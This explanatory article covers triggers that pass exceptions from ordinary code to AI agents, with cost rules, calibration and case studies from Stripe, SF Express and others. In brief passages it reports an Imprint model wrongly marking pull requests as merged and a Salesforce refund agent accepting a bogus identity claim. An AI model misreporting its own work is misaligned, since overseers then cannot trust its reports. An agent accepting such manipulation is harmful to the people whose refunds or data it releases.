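# How Triggers That Pass Work from Ordinary Code to AI Agents Misfire and Are Manipulated

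## Systems that run on code and call an agent for exceptions

Many software systems handle routine work with ordinary code and call an AI agent only for cases the code cannot settle. The code is called the deterministic path because the same input always gives the same result. The agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and can use tools, such as a database query or a command line. A trigger is the test that determines whether a case goes from the code to the agent. Passing the case to the agent is called escalation, a word that also covers any other handover from a cheaper decision-maker to a more expensive one.

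A firm might use code to pay its suppliers. The code reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order, compares the amounts and schedules the payment. If an invoice has an order number that isn't in the database, the lookup fails, the trigger fires, and the program starts an agent and gives it the invoice and the error message. The agent might search past correspondence, find that the supplier has changed its numbering, and either correct the record or refer the matter to a clerk. Meanwhile, the code continues processing the other invoices.

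Price and speed are two reasons to keep the agent out of ordinary work. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft Azure that resolves faults in a cloud network. A full agent run uses roughly 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language model providers bill for) and takes seconds to minutes. A coded procedure for the same fault uses no tokens and finishes in milliseconds.

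The other reason is reliability. Qi, Zhang and colleagues point out in *LLM-as-Code* (2026) that a language model draws each decision from a probability distribution, so small error rates compound over a long task. If a model picks the right next step 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets through 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. A loop in code runs the stated number of times. *Building an internal agent* describes a model at the company Imprint that marked which pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) had already gone through. It sometimes marked ones that had not, and colleagues then ignored those requests, so Imprint moved the job into code. Mui, in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, recounts a test at Salesforce in which a refund agent accepted the words "my very valid and very verified email" as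 proof of identity. Salesforce then moved the identity check into code.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving control with the program. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning tasks with many constraints. Code fixed the order of steps and called a model only at set points. The system passed 35.56% of the tasks, against 18.00% for the best earlier system using the same model. But the program called the model as a regular part of the work, so the result is relevant to whether code or the model should control the sequence and hardly helps decide when to send an exception to an agent. The paper also concedes that open-ended work with no known structure may go better with the model in charge.

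Systems commonly mix ordinary code with model calls. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public workflows that use a language model on n8n, a platform for automating business processes. The most common arrangement of steps around a model call, at 27%, was ordinary logic both before and after it.

### Stripe's blueprints

The payments company Stripe runs unattended coding agents that it calls minions. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that they produced over 1,300 pull requests a week, up from 1,000 in earlier trials. The agents write all the code, and people review every pull request. By May, *Stripe Minions* (Gray, 2026) put the figure at thousands a week.

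Each run follows a workflow written in code, which Stripe's own account, *Minions*, calls a blueprint. Each step is either plain code or an agent working on a narrow task. An agent carries out the "Implement task" step and is largely free to decide how to write the change. Plain code carries out "Run configured linters", which checks the change for style and common faults, and "Push changes", which sends it to the shared repository.

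After the push, Stripe's test system selects the relevant tests from more than three million and runs them. Some tests come with a ready-made repair, which code applies automatically if they fail. If a failed test has no such repair, the blueprint sends the failure to an agent step called "Fix CI failures" (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic testing of each change). The agent gets one attempt. The code then pushes and tests a second time, and the branch goes back to the human operator whether or not the tests pass. Stripe justifies the limit by cost and by diminishing returns from repeated rounds.

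Fixed rules pass a failing test from code to the agent, and then from the agent to a person. The blueprint as a whole fits the design less closely, because the agent also does the main job, which is writing the change.

Malik's network system comes closer to running on code by default and calling an agent only for exceptions. An incident that matches no playbook (a written procedure for a known fault) goes to an agent. The agent may read whatever it needs but must wait for human approval before changing anything. If the same solution keeps working, the system turns it into code in stages. By default, the first stage requires at least ten successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them. Removing the model altogether requires at least 50 further clean runs and a human review of the logic. At launch, the agent handled practically every run. Eight months later, about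 45% of runs used code alone, 30% used code with a model at particular steps, and 25% used the agent. These figures come from one organisation, and Malik expects less benefit where most incidents are new.

### What a trigger tests

The crudest trigger is an outside event, such as someone filing a ticket or posting a message. The first part of Stripe's *Minions* reports that most runs of the company's agents, called minions, start from a message in the chat program Slack. Stripe's test system also automatically opens a ticket when it finds a flaky test, one that passes and fails unpredictably, and each ticket has a button that starts a minion. An event trigger does not check whether ordinary code could have handled the problem. It also misses problems that nobody reports, and anyone who can file a ticket can start the agent.

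A failure trigger fires when the program detects a failure: an exception (the error signal that stops a program's normal course), a timeout, or an output that fails a format check. Designers can set a high threshold for calling the agent. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), the program keeps a map of the tools that could lead to its goal, each with a weight. When a tool fails, the program sets that tool's weight to infinity and computes the remaining route with the lowest total weight, in under a millisecond and without a model. It consults the model only when no route remains.

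A failure trigger misses wrong answers that are well formed. A format check can confirm that an amount is a number with two decimals, but not that it is the right number. Many builders also switch off the error signal that the trigger needs by letting the program carry on after an error. Only 1,829 of the 6,003 workflows that Tang and colleagues studied had any of the platform's error handling. The most common kinds were local settings, such as carrying on after an error or trying again, and a dedicated step that starts a separate response to an error was rare.

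Another kind of trigger fires when no rule matches. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach for repairing data systems. Written rules first check each incident and send known faults straight to a tested remedy. Incidents the rules cannot resolve go to a group of agents, which may choose only from an approved list of actions. The paper presents a reference design without trial results. The weakness of this trigger is that the wrong rule can match, in which case no agent is called. If an invoice from a new supplier matches the rule for an old supplier with a similar name, the money will go to the old supplier.

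Score triggers fire when a number crosses a threshold. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether one region of a Java application's memory is more than 90% full and, if so, takes a different diagnostic path. The condition is unambiguous, but it treats 89% and 20% alike and misses any fault that leaves memory use unchanged. A score can also measure something other than how much the agent is needed. Sentry, which makes software that collects errors from running applications, offers a repair agent that can start automatically. Sentry's *Autofix* documentation lists a sufficient "fixability score" among the conditions. This score is a separate model's estimate of how straightforward the issue is to resolve, so a severe error can score too low to start the agent automatically.

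Sentry also requires that the issue has occurred at least ten times, and at least once in the last 14 days. This filters out one-off noise, but the first nine occurrences don't start the agent, and a serious error that happens once a year may never reach ten. An issue that fails any of Sentry's conditions stays out of the automatic flow, though a person can still start the agent by hand.

### Errors that raise no signal

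Ordinary code does not indicate uncertainty, and it returns a wrong result in the same form and at the same speed as a right one. If a wrong result passes every check, matches a rule and leaves every score unchanged, no trigger fires.

Silent failures make up a large share of failures even in mature software. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) sampled bug reports from nine widely used systems, mostly databases, file systems and similar software. On average, 39% of the sampled failures violated a guarantee to users without a crash, timeout or error message, ranging from 20% to 57% by system. In one case Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, lost messages after confirming to the sender that it had stored them. In 87% of the 109 cases studied closely, the documentation or settings explicitly stated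 the violated guarantee, so vague specifications were not the main problem.

The same mechanism applies to an invoice program, but the 39% figure should not be applied to one, because an invoice program is far simpler than a distributed database. The figure may also be too low for the systems studied, since a bug report exists only if somebody eventually noticed the bug.

Developers can make a silent error raise a signal by writing a check for what the result ought to mean. MongoDB, the database with the lowest share of silent failures in that sample, keeps its internal checks switched on in the released product, so some violations cause crashes. Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, built a tool that converts a system's existing tests into checks that run in live operation. With hundreds of these checks in place, the tool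 caught 15 of 20 real silent failures that they reproduced, in a median of 0.188 seconds, but missed the other five. The checks alert human operators, but the same alert could start an agent.

### Routers and cascades

Much of the research on escalation concerns systems in which one language model hands over to another. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) divides these systems into two designs. A router picks a model based on the request, before any model answers. A cascade tries a small, cheap model first and calls a larger one if the first answer looks poor. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a router cannot change its choice once an answer comes back, while the usual cascade can move to another model but only in a fixed order.

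Triggers attached to ordinary code resemble either routers or cascades. A trigger that fires because no rule matches acts before the code has produced anything, as a router does. A trigger that fires on a failed format check acts after the code has made an attempt, as in a cascade. Two differences limit how far the findings on routers and cascades apply to these triggers.

Ordinary code doesn't produce a confidence score with its output. The invoice program, for example, returns only an amount. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and cascades can use those probabilities, or a confidence score, to judge whether an answer is doubtful. To get a score for code, somebody has to build and maintain a separate component, as Sentry did for fixability, and that component can make its own errors.

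The agent can also usually do more than the code. In a plain cascade, both models answer the same question, so a mistaken escalation mostly wastes money. An agent that takes over from code also has tools. Sentry's agent can propose changes to a customer's software. Stripe's minions run with full permissions and no confirmation prompts, which Stripe considers safe because each works on an isolated machine without access to real user data or live services. A system can be designed without this gap, however. *Building an internal agent* describes coded scripts at Imprint that have the same tools and permissions as the model.

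### Four outcomes, with an invoice example

In each case, the trigger either fires or doesn't, and the code alone would be either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. An escalation is warranted if the code would have got the case wrong and needless if the code would have got it right. When the trigger doesn't fire, the result is a correct non-escalation if the code handles the case correctly, and a missed escalation if the code gets it wrong and the agent would have got it right.

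In an invented example, a firm pays 10,000 invoices a day, and its code gets 200 of them wrong. A wrong payment costs $50 and an agent run costs $0.50. The agent mishandles 5% of the invoices it receives. The trigger passes the agent 180 of the 200 invoices the code gets wrong, along with 490 that the code gets right.

| | Code would be wrong | Code would be right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 180 (warranted) | 490 (needless) | 670 |
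| Trigger does not fire | 20 (missed) | 9,310 (correct) | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that need escalation, is 2%, and the escalation rate is 6.7%. The trigger finds 90% of the bad invoices, but only 27% of the invoices it sends to the agent are bad, because sound invoices outnumber bad ones 49 to 1. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the two prices.

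The agent's own errors make the table slightly inexact. Of the 180 bad invoices it receives, it settles about 171 correctly and leaves 9 wrong. It also mishandles 24 or 25 of the 490 sound invoices it receives, which the code would have paid correctly, so a needless escalation can cost more than the fee for the run. The agent would probably have failed on one of the 20 bad invoices that never reached it, so strictly about 19 count as missed escalations.

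The firm can count its 670 escalations from the log and estimate how many were needless by checking the agent's work. The 20 bad payments are much harder to find because they are among the 9,330 invoices that triggered no escalation. The firm will learn of one only if a supplier complains or somebody audits a sample.

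## When passing a case to the agent pays

Passing a case to the agent is worthwhile under three conditions. The trigger must pick out cases that the code is likely to get wrong, before the wrong result takes effect. The agent must do better than the code on those cases. The improvement must also be worth more than the agent costs. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. For example, an excellent, cheap agent doesn't help if the trigger can't identify which cases to send it.

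### The cost rule

The theory starts with machines that read printed characters and can either name a character or reject it, leaving it to a person. C. K. Chow worked out when the machine should reject a character in two papers, one from 1957 and the other, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, from 1970. If a rejection costs a tenth as much as an error, the machine should reject every character that it is more than 10% likely to misread. In general, the threshold is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error.

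*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for a language model that can act on its own prediction or escalate the decision to a person. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

Both results include a fixed cost for handing a case over but leave out mistakes made afterwards. Agents make mistakes, so the calculation has to include them. For a given case, let p be the probability that the code is wrong and q the probability that the agent is wrong. Let L be the loss from an error and C the cost of an agent run.

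- If the code keeps the case, the expected cost is pL.
- If the agent takes the case, the expected cost is C + qL.

Escalating is cheaper when pL > C + qL. Dividing by L gives the rule:

p > C/L + q

Passing a case to the agent is worthwhile only when the code's probability of error exceeds the agent's on the same case by more than the agent's cost divided by the cost of an error. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the equivalent result for a cascade of two classifiers (programs that assign each input to a category). It also shows that the loss from wrongly passing or keeping a case equals the case's distance from the threshold, so misjudging a borderline case does little harm.

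In the invoice example, an agent run costs $0.50 and a wrong payment costs $50, so C/L is 1%. If the agent made no mistakes, the firm should escalate every invoice that the code is more than 1% likely to get wrong. The real agent mishandles 5% of invoices, which raises the threshold to 6%. Most of that threshold comes from the agent's mistakes, so halving its error rate would lower the threshold to 3.5%, while halving its price would lower it only to 5.5%.

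The average invoice has a 2% chance of going wrong, well below the 6% break-even point. If the firm sent all 10,000 invoices to the agent, it would pay $5,000 for the runs and make about 500 wrong payments, for a total of $30,000 a day. That is three times the $10,000 it loses with the code alone. If it sends only the invoices selected by the trigger from the earlier table, it pays $335 for 670 runs and still makes 53 or 54 wrong payments, for a total of about $3,000 a day, 70% less than with the code alone.

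The invoices this trigger selects have an average 27% chance of being bad, but the rule applies to each invoice separately. Suppose 100 of the 670 have only a 3% chance. Leaving one of those with the code costs $1.50 on average and escalating it costs $3.00, so the firm would save $150 a day by tightening the trigger to exclude them.

The rule assumes that the agent's errors cost the same as the code's. An agent with tools may do more damage, for instance by changing a supplier's bank details when the code would only have mispaid one invoice. If the agent's errors cost twice as much on average, the threshold in the example rises to 11%. The rule also assumes that p and q are known, but estimates of both are often inaccurate.

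### Telling which cases the code will get wrong

Selective prediction is the study of systems that can decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) is a standard reference. Researchers measure these systems by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Lowering coverage should lower the risk, provided the system declines the cases it is more likely to get wrong.

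On its own, the invoice code settles every invoice (100% coverage) and gets 2% wrong. With the trigger, it settles 93.3% of invoices and gets 0.21% of those wrong. If the firm passed the same number of invoices to the agent at random, the code's error rate on the rest would stay at about 2%, so all of the improvement comes from the trigger's ability to rank cases by risk. Selective prediction does not account for what happens to the declined cases, so the coverage and error rate would be the same even if the agent got every invoice it received wrong.

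The confidence levels that rule-based code assigns to its decisions may be of little use for picking out the wrong ones. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese logistics company SF Express in which code decides appeals over who is liable for damaged parcels and rates its confidence in each decision. On 139 test cases, it rated its confidence "high" for 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones. A trigger that escalated everything below "high" would catch 36% of the errors but also escalate 30% of the correct decisions, which is barely better than picking at random. Zha and colleagues conclude that a confidence-based fallback would need a separate classifier.

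Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, got a more useful signal by running many small programs on the same case. Their system, PAJAMA, decides which of two chatbot answers is better. A language model writes 80 candidate programs, each scoring answers on one of ten criteria, such as relevance or clarity. The system keeps the programs that do best on sample pairs where the better answer is known, about 15 on average. A statistical model then weighs their votes and estimates the probability that each answer is better. If that probability is close to 50%, PAJAMA passes the pair to a language model to judge.

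This signal chose cases better than random selection did, and better than escalating the longest questions or answers. Huang and colleagues also trained a separate router to choose cases. It barely beat random selection with 2,170 labelled examples and needed 78,930 to roughly match the programs' own signal. A firm with a single code path has no committee and usually lacks that many labelled cases. It could write a second, independent implementation and escalate disagreements, but this would work only if the two failed on different cases.

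### Whether the agent does better on those cases

Cases that are hard for the code may be hard for the agent too. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel argued that a system that can pass decisions to another decision-maker should learn where that decision-maker is strong and weak, as well as where the system itself is unsure. They called this "learning to defer".

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train such a system from samples of the expert's decisions. A classifier learns to answer, and a rejector learns when to hand over. Training cannot directly minimise the number of mistakes, because that number changes in jumps, so it doesn't show which small adjustments would help. Mozannar and Sontag instead minimise a smooth substitute and prove that it is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising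 it leads to the best rule. That rule puts no penalty on handing over, so it defers whenever the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right. Applying this approach to a system that runs on code would require a record of how the agent performs on a range of cases, including some that the code now handles itself.

Often there is no such record, and the trigger has only an estimate of the code's own reliability. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the first model's confidence is enough if ranking cases by its chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by how far that chance exceeds the second model's. The two orders always match when the second model has the same error rate on every case, like the 5% assumed for the invoice agent.

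They also identify situations where the two orders differ. The second model may be a specialist. For example, an invoice agent might be very good at tracing renumbered purchase orders but worse than the code at converting currencies. A trigger that fires when the code's confidence is low would then send the agent currency cases that it makes worse. A case may also have no reliable right answer, as when people labelled similar examples inconsistently. Both models then do equally badly, so escalating doesn't help. The orders can also differ when conditions change after training.

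In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) measured the benefit of escalation in cascades of language models, using eight models, five benchmarks of questions and programming tasks, and nine scores for deciding when to escalate. The best cascade of two models beat the best single model available for the same money by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. This gives some reason to doubt designs in which code hands over to a small model and the small model to a full agent, though none of the cascades tested began with ordinary code.

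Bouchard traces the result to what the scores measure. Scores are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bouchard proves that the advantage over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, depends on the difference between how well the score separates right from wrong answers for the current model and how well it does so for whatever answers next. A score that mostly reflects how hard the question is does well on both, so the two largely cancel.

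In a simulation, Bouchard gave every model a score with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for real scores. When the scores reflected only the current model's own correctness, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. When they mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, that gain vanished, although the AUROC was still 0.9. On two benchmarks, selecting cases by the first model's score then did worse than selecting them at random, by 1.1 and 1.8 points.

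Code and agents may share fewer weaknesses than two language models do. Code often fails because nobody wrote a rule for the case, and an agent doesn't need one. But both can fail when information is missing. If the scan of an invoice is unreadable and the supplier can't be reached, the agent will do no better than the code.

### The fallback at SF Express

The clearest test of a fallback behind ordinary code went badly. In the SF Express system, the code recommends approving or rejecting each appeal, and a human auditor makes the final decision. Zha and colleagues drew the first rules from recordings of two expert auditors at work, then sorted the errors by cause and patched the rules. The production version is 1,193 lines of Python, with about nine layers of rules that run in strict order. The code stops at the first rule that reaches a decision.

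The program contains a language model fallback that never runs. A rule just before it approves any remaining case in which the packaging is recorded as intact and nothing points strongly to rejection. Zha and colleagues removed this rule so that the undecided cases went to Claude Opus 4.6, and compared the results on three sets of past cases.

| Test set | Approving everything | Code alone | Code with fallback | Sent to the model | Wrong rejections |
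|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 993 cases used to develop the rules | 74.6% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 13.3% | 44, then 59 |
| 1,462 held-out cases | 76.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% | 15.6% | 59, then 140 |
| 894 recent cases | 74.6% | 76.8% | 72.5% | 19.7% | 86, then 96 |

The fallback lowered accuracy by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.3 percentage points on the three sets. On two of them, the code with its fallback did worse than a program that approves everything. The entire loss came from the minority of cases that the code passed to the model. On those cases, the figures imply that the model was right about 8, 19 and 22 percentage points less often than the default approval it replaced.

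The default was so hard to beat because auditors approve about 75% of appeals, so code that approves by default is right about three times in four without knowing anything about the case. The model leaned towards rejection, and Zha and colleagues attribute the whole loss to wrong rejections. That explanation fits the first two sets, but the third had roughly 38 more errors and only ten more wrong rejections, so something else must have gone wrong there too.

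Accuracy counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally, but SF Express prefers wrong rejections. According to a comment in the code, this is because an auditor can review a wrong rejection, while an approval is irreversible. On the held-out set, the fallback produced 81 more wrong rejections but only about 42 more errors in total, so it must have prevented about 39 wrong approvals. If a wrong approval costs more than about twice as much as a wrong rejection, the fallback reduced the cost of errors on that set, before the model's fee.

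Zha and colleagues limit their claim to tasks like this one, in which one answer is much more common than the other. They found that accuracy fell as more cases went to the model and saw no sign of the "sweet spot" at 5 to 15% that designers often hope for. But they tested each set only with no fallback and with one fixed way of selecting cases, so a more selective trigger might still have helped. They also warn that the auditors saw the system's recommendation before deciding. If that swayed them, the figures overstate the system's accuracy by an unknown amount.

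On the 139 cases mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 with no rules scored 82.7%, while the code scored 74.1%, below the 77.0% for approving everything. Zha and colleagues explain that they had tuned the code to production traffic and that this sample had a different mix of cases. On the first production set, the same model with a minimal prompt scored only 43.8%. Whether it helped to give the model the difficult cases therefore depended heavily on which cases they were.

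### Escalation that raised accuracy

PAJAMA's programs alone chose the right answer in 78.1% of pairs, averaged over five datasets. Huang and colleagues then combined the programs with different language models and varied the share of pairs they sent to the model, always starting with the pairs where the programs' verdicts were least certain. The table shows five of these combinations.

| Model | Model alone | Best mix with the programs | Share escalated in the best mix |
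|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 53.9% | 77.4% | 3.4%, the lowest tested |
| OLMo-2 7B | 75.0% | 80.0% | 32.4% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 79.7% | 81.0% | 42.1% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 81.6% | 82.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.7% | 87.7% | 100% |

The best share of pairs to pass to the model depended on how accurate it was compared with the programs. A much weaker model made results worse as soon as it judged any pairs. With a clearly stronger model, results kept improving until it judged every pair, so only speed or cost would justify leaving any to the programs. When the model was about as accurate as the programs, results peaked when it judged a third to two fifths of the pairs.

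OLMo-2 7B was less accurate than the programs overall, yet it raised the combined result by almost two points. Judging from the figures, it was about 6 points better than the programs on the third of pairs they were least sure of, and about 7 points worse on the rest. An agent's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is worth calling. The combination also judged 47 pairs a second, compared with 16 for the model alone.

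Two features of the test may favour escalation. In two of the five datasets, the answer counted as correct is the verdict of another language model, GPT-4, which may favour model judges over programs. Huang and colleagues also dropped pairs on which human annotators tied or strongly disagreed, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases where escalation is wasted.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

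In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested a guard that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as a shell command or web request, before it runs. The guard's 170 rules return a verdict of allow, warn, block or review in about two milliseconds. In a second version, the language model DeepSeek-V3 also judged every action the rules had not blocked, and the guard adopted the more severe of the two verdicts.

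| | Rules only | Rules and model |
|---|---|---|
| **300 internal scenarios** | | |
| Dangerous actions missed | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| False alarms on safe actions | 2.3% | 9.0% |
| Correct verdicts | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| **630 independent scenarios** | | |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on safe actions | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Correct verdicts | 95.4% | 90.5% |

This design was bound to produce more false alarms because it always used the more severe verdict. The model could add alarms but could not cancel those the rules had raised by mistake.

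The larger set has 344 dangerous actions and 188 safe ones, so the model prevented about 21 misses but caused about 5 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss can destroy a production database. Yang recommends the model for such settings and the rules alone for interactive developer tools, where every needless refusal annoys the user. In ordinary use, though, safe actions far outnumber dangerous ones, so false alarms would matter much more than they do in this test.

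Yang attributes the drop in correct verdicts to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones. That can't explain the drop in the larger set, where most actions are dangerous. The guard gave about 31 fewer correct verdicts there. Most of that drop probably came from the 98 moderately risky actions, which call for a warning and may have received a harsher verdict.

A narrower trigger did better. In a pilot on the internal scenarios, the guard called the model only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses but only about 30% of the increase in false alarms.

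### The price of a fallback under load

*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a guard that sits in front of a web application and stops users from reaching other people's records. Code looks up a record's owner in the application's own database and settles 88 to 90% of decisions. A language model handles the rest, mainly by checking whether a response contains another user's data.

For a run of 55 requests, the combined system made about 3.9 model calls and cost $0.003, with a median delay of about one millisecond. A single agent without the fast path in code made 32.7 calls, cost $0.029 and took 1.39 seconds. A team of specialised agents made 65 calls, cost $0.067 and took 2.9 seconds. The combined system was also no less accurate. On the main test application, it blocked every attack without a false alarm, while the single agent blocked 83% of attacks and wrongly stopped 7.9% of legitimate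 requests.

Code alone stopped four of the five attacks on that application. The model caught the fifth, which leaked data through the application's response, which the code's ownership check did not cover. On five other applications, code alone stopped every attack. Ndebugre adds that the result does not show that only a language model could have caught the leak.

Escalation can slow a busy system even when the median delay is short. Ndebugre sent 300 requests at the same time, with 10% of them going to the model. The median request took 27.7 milliseconds, but the escalated ones took about two seconds. The guarded application handled 42 requests a second, compared with 232 without the guard. C in the cost rule therefore has to include delays and lost capacity as well as the fee. A full agent run can take minutes, so it would usually add more to C than these short model calls.

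### What separated help from harm

Whether escalation helped depended largely on what would have happened to the case without it. At SF Express, an undecided appeal was approved, which was right most of the time. An undecided pair in PAJAMA was close to a coin toss, and in *BACGUARD* the leaking response would have gone to the attacker. In the cost rule, p was fairly low at SF Express and high in the other two, so a mediocre model could improve on the default outcome in PAJAMA but not at SF Express.

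The triggers also detected different things. PAJAMA's trigger measured disagreement between programs, which tends to go with error. The SF Express trigger fired when no rule had found a decisive reason, but the absence of a decisive reason to reject was decent evidence for approval. A "no rule matches" trigger can easily misfire this way, because its designer may treat a case as unresolved when the base rate has already more or less resolved it.

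The fallback also needs information that the code lacks. The model in *BACGUARD* read the response and received verified facts about who had asked for it. DeepSeek-V3 in *AgentTrust* had no information about the project it was guarding, and flagged routine work such as copying files to a staging server (a machine for testing changes before release). Yang suggests supplying that context. SF Express's auditors follow conventions that no document describes. For example, the prefix "C:" in a reviewer's comment signals approval, and a model that hasn't learned this will misread the case.

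In all four systems, the fallback was a language model answering a set question about material it was given. An agent with tools might do better on the same cases because it could look for missing information by checking past correspondence or asking the supplier. It would also cost more per case and could do more damage when wrong, so both sides of the cost rule would change.

No fallback can resolve some cases. Zha and colleagues examined the errors that remained when a language model directly applied a version of their rules, and attributed about 40% of them to appeals whose correct outcome was ambiguous. A better agent would not settle those appeals, and a trigger that fires on uncertainty will keep passing them on.

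## Miscalibrated triggers

The cost rule compares the code's chance of error on a case with a threshold, which is 6% in the invoice example, but the trigger has only an estimate of that chance. The estimate may be too high or too low, which is a failure of calibration, or it may rank cases badly, which is a failure of discrimination. A trigger that does well on one of these measures can still be useless.

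### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Let f(X) be the score for case X, and let Y be 1 if the code gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give the standard definition of perfect calibration:

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

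If the score is calibrated, the code is wrong on 10% of the invoices with a score of 10%, 3% of those with a score of 3%, and so on for every score. Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is how well the score ranks bad cases above sound ones. AUROC does not measure calibration, as Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) point out in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*.

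Suppose the firm gives every invoice a score of 2%. The code gets 2% of invoices wrong, so this score is perfectly calibrated. But it never reaches the 6% threshold, so the trigger never fires and all 200 bad invoices go through. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a predictor can be calibrated by giving the base rate for every input. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold below 2% sends every invoice to the agent, which costs three times as much as using the code alone.

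Suppose another score gives every bad invoice 3% and every sound one 0.5%. The ranking is perfect, but the calibration is terrible, because the code mishandles every invoice that scores 3%. With a 6% threshold this trigger never fires either, but the firm can fix it by lowering the threshold to 1%.

Recalibration uses cases with known outcomes to convert raw scores into better-calibrated ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that if the conversion preserves the order of the scores, it cannot change which cases a system declines at a given rate. In their tests on three image classifiers, temperature scaling, a common method that adjusts all of a model's confidence levels with a single number, consistently improved calibration but left the shortfall from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained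 networks reduced the shortfall most, because it changed the order of the scores.

The SF Express code's confidence labels barely separated right decisions from wrong ones, so recalibration would only replace "high" with an error rate of about 24% and the lower ratings with about 30%. Recalibration is still worth doing when the threshold comes from the cost rule, because an uncalibrated score of 6% doesn't mean a 6% chance of error.

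### Measuring calibration

Some common measures mix the two properties. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a Brier score may improve for reasons other than better calibration. The Brier score also looks good when errors are rare. Giving every invoice 2% yields a Brier score of 0.0196, and the perfectly ranked score above yields 0.0188. Both look excellent next to the 0.25 from giving every invoice 50%, but these numbers don't show that the perfectly ranked score could catch every error and the constant 2% none.

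Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures only calibration. The usual method sorts cases into bins by score, measures the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Rossellini and colleagues note that these estimates are unstable and biased, and that in many practical settings no method can estimate ECE reliably from a finite sample.

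Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure better suited to thresholds, the cutoff calibration error. It is the largest gap, over all possible ranges of scores, between the number of errors the scores predict and the number that occur, as a share of all cases. They show that it can be estimated efficiently from a sample and prove that it sets an upper limit on the loss from using a threshold on an imperfect score.

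In the invoice example, a needless escalation costs $3.00, and failing to escalate a bad invoice costs $47, the $50 loss minus the $3.00 that escalation would have cost. If the cutoff calibration error is 0.001, meaning that no range of scores is off by more than 10 invoices a day, the 6% threshold costs at most $1,000 a day more than the best threshold on the same score.

That guarantee also holds for the constant 2% score, which has a cutoff calibration error of zero. No threshold on that score beats never escalating, so the firm loses nothing by setting the threshold at 6%. It still loses $10,000 a day because the score is useless.

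### Overconfidence and underconfidence

An overconfident score understates the code's chance of error, so some work that should go to the agent stays with the code. For example, an invoice with a 10% chance of being wrong but a score of 4% stays with the code at an expected cost of $5, when the agent would have cost $3. An underconfident score overstates the chance of error and causes needless escalations. An invoice with a 2% chance of being wrong but a score of 7% goes to the agent for $3, when leaving it with the code would have cost $1 on average.

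A bias that is the same for every case has the same effect as moving the threshold. Let p be the true chance of error, b the bias and t the threshold. The trigger fires when p + b > t, or p > t − b. A score that is always four percentage points too low turns a 6% threshold into a 10% one, and a score four points too high turns it into a 2% one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the equivalent result for a model that estimates its own chance of being right, and show that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

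When errors are rare, overestimating the chance of error can cost more than underestimating it by the same amount. Most cases have a low chance of error, so scores that are too high can push many of them over the threshold. If 2,000 of the day's invoices have a 3% chance of error, a score that is four points too high sends them all to the agent and wastes $3,000. A score that is four points too low keeps back only invoices with a true chance between 6% and 10%, and there may be few of those.

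The firm can cancel a constant bias by moving the threshold by the same amount. That doesn't work if the bias differs between kinds of case. A score might be four points too low for invoices in foreign currencies and four points too high for domestic ones. It could look well calibrated on average, but moving the threshold to reduce errors in one group would increase them in the other.

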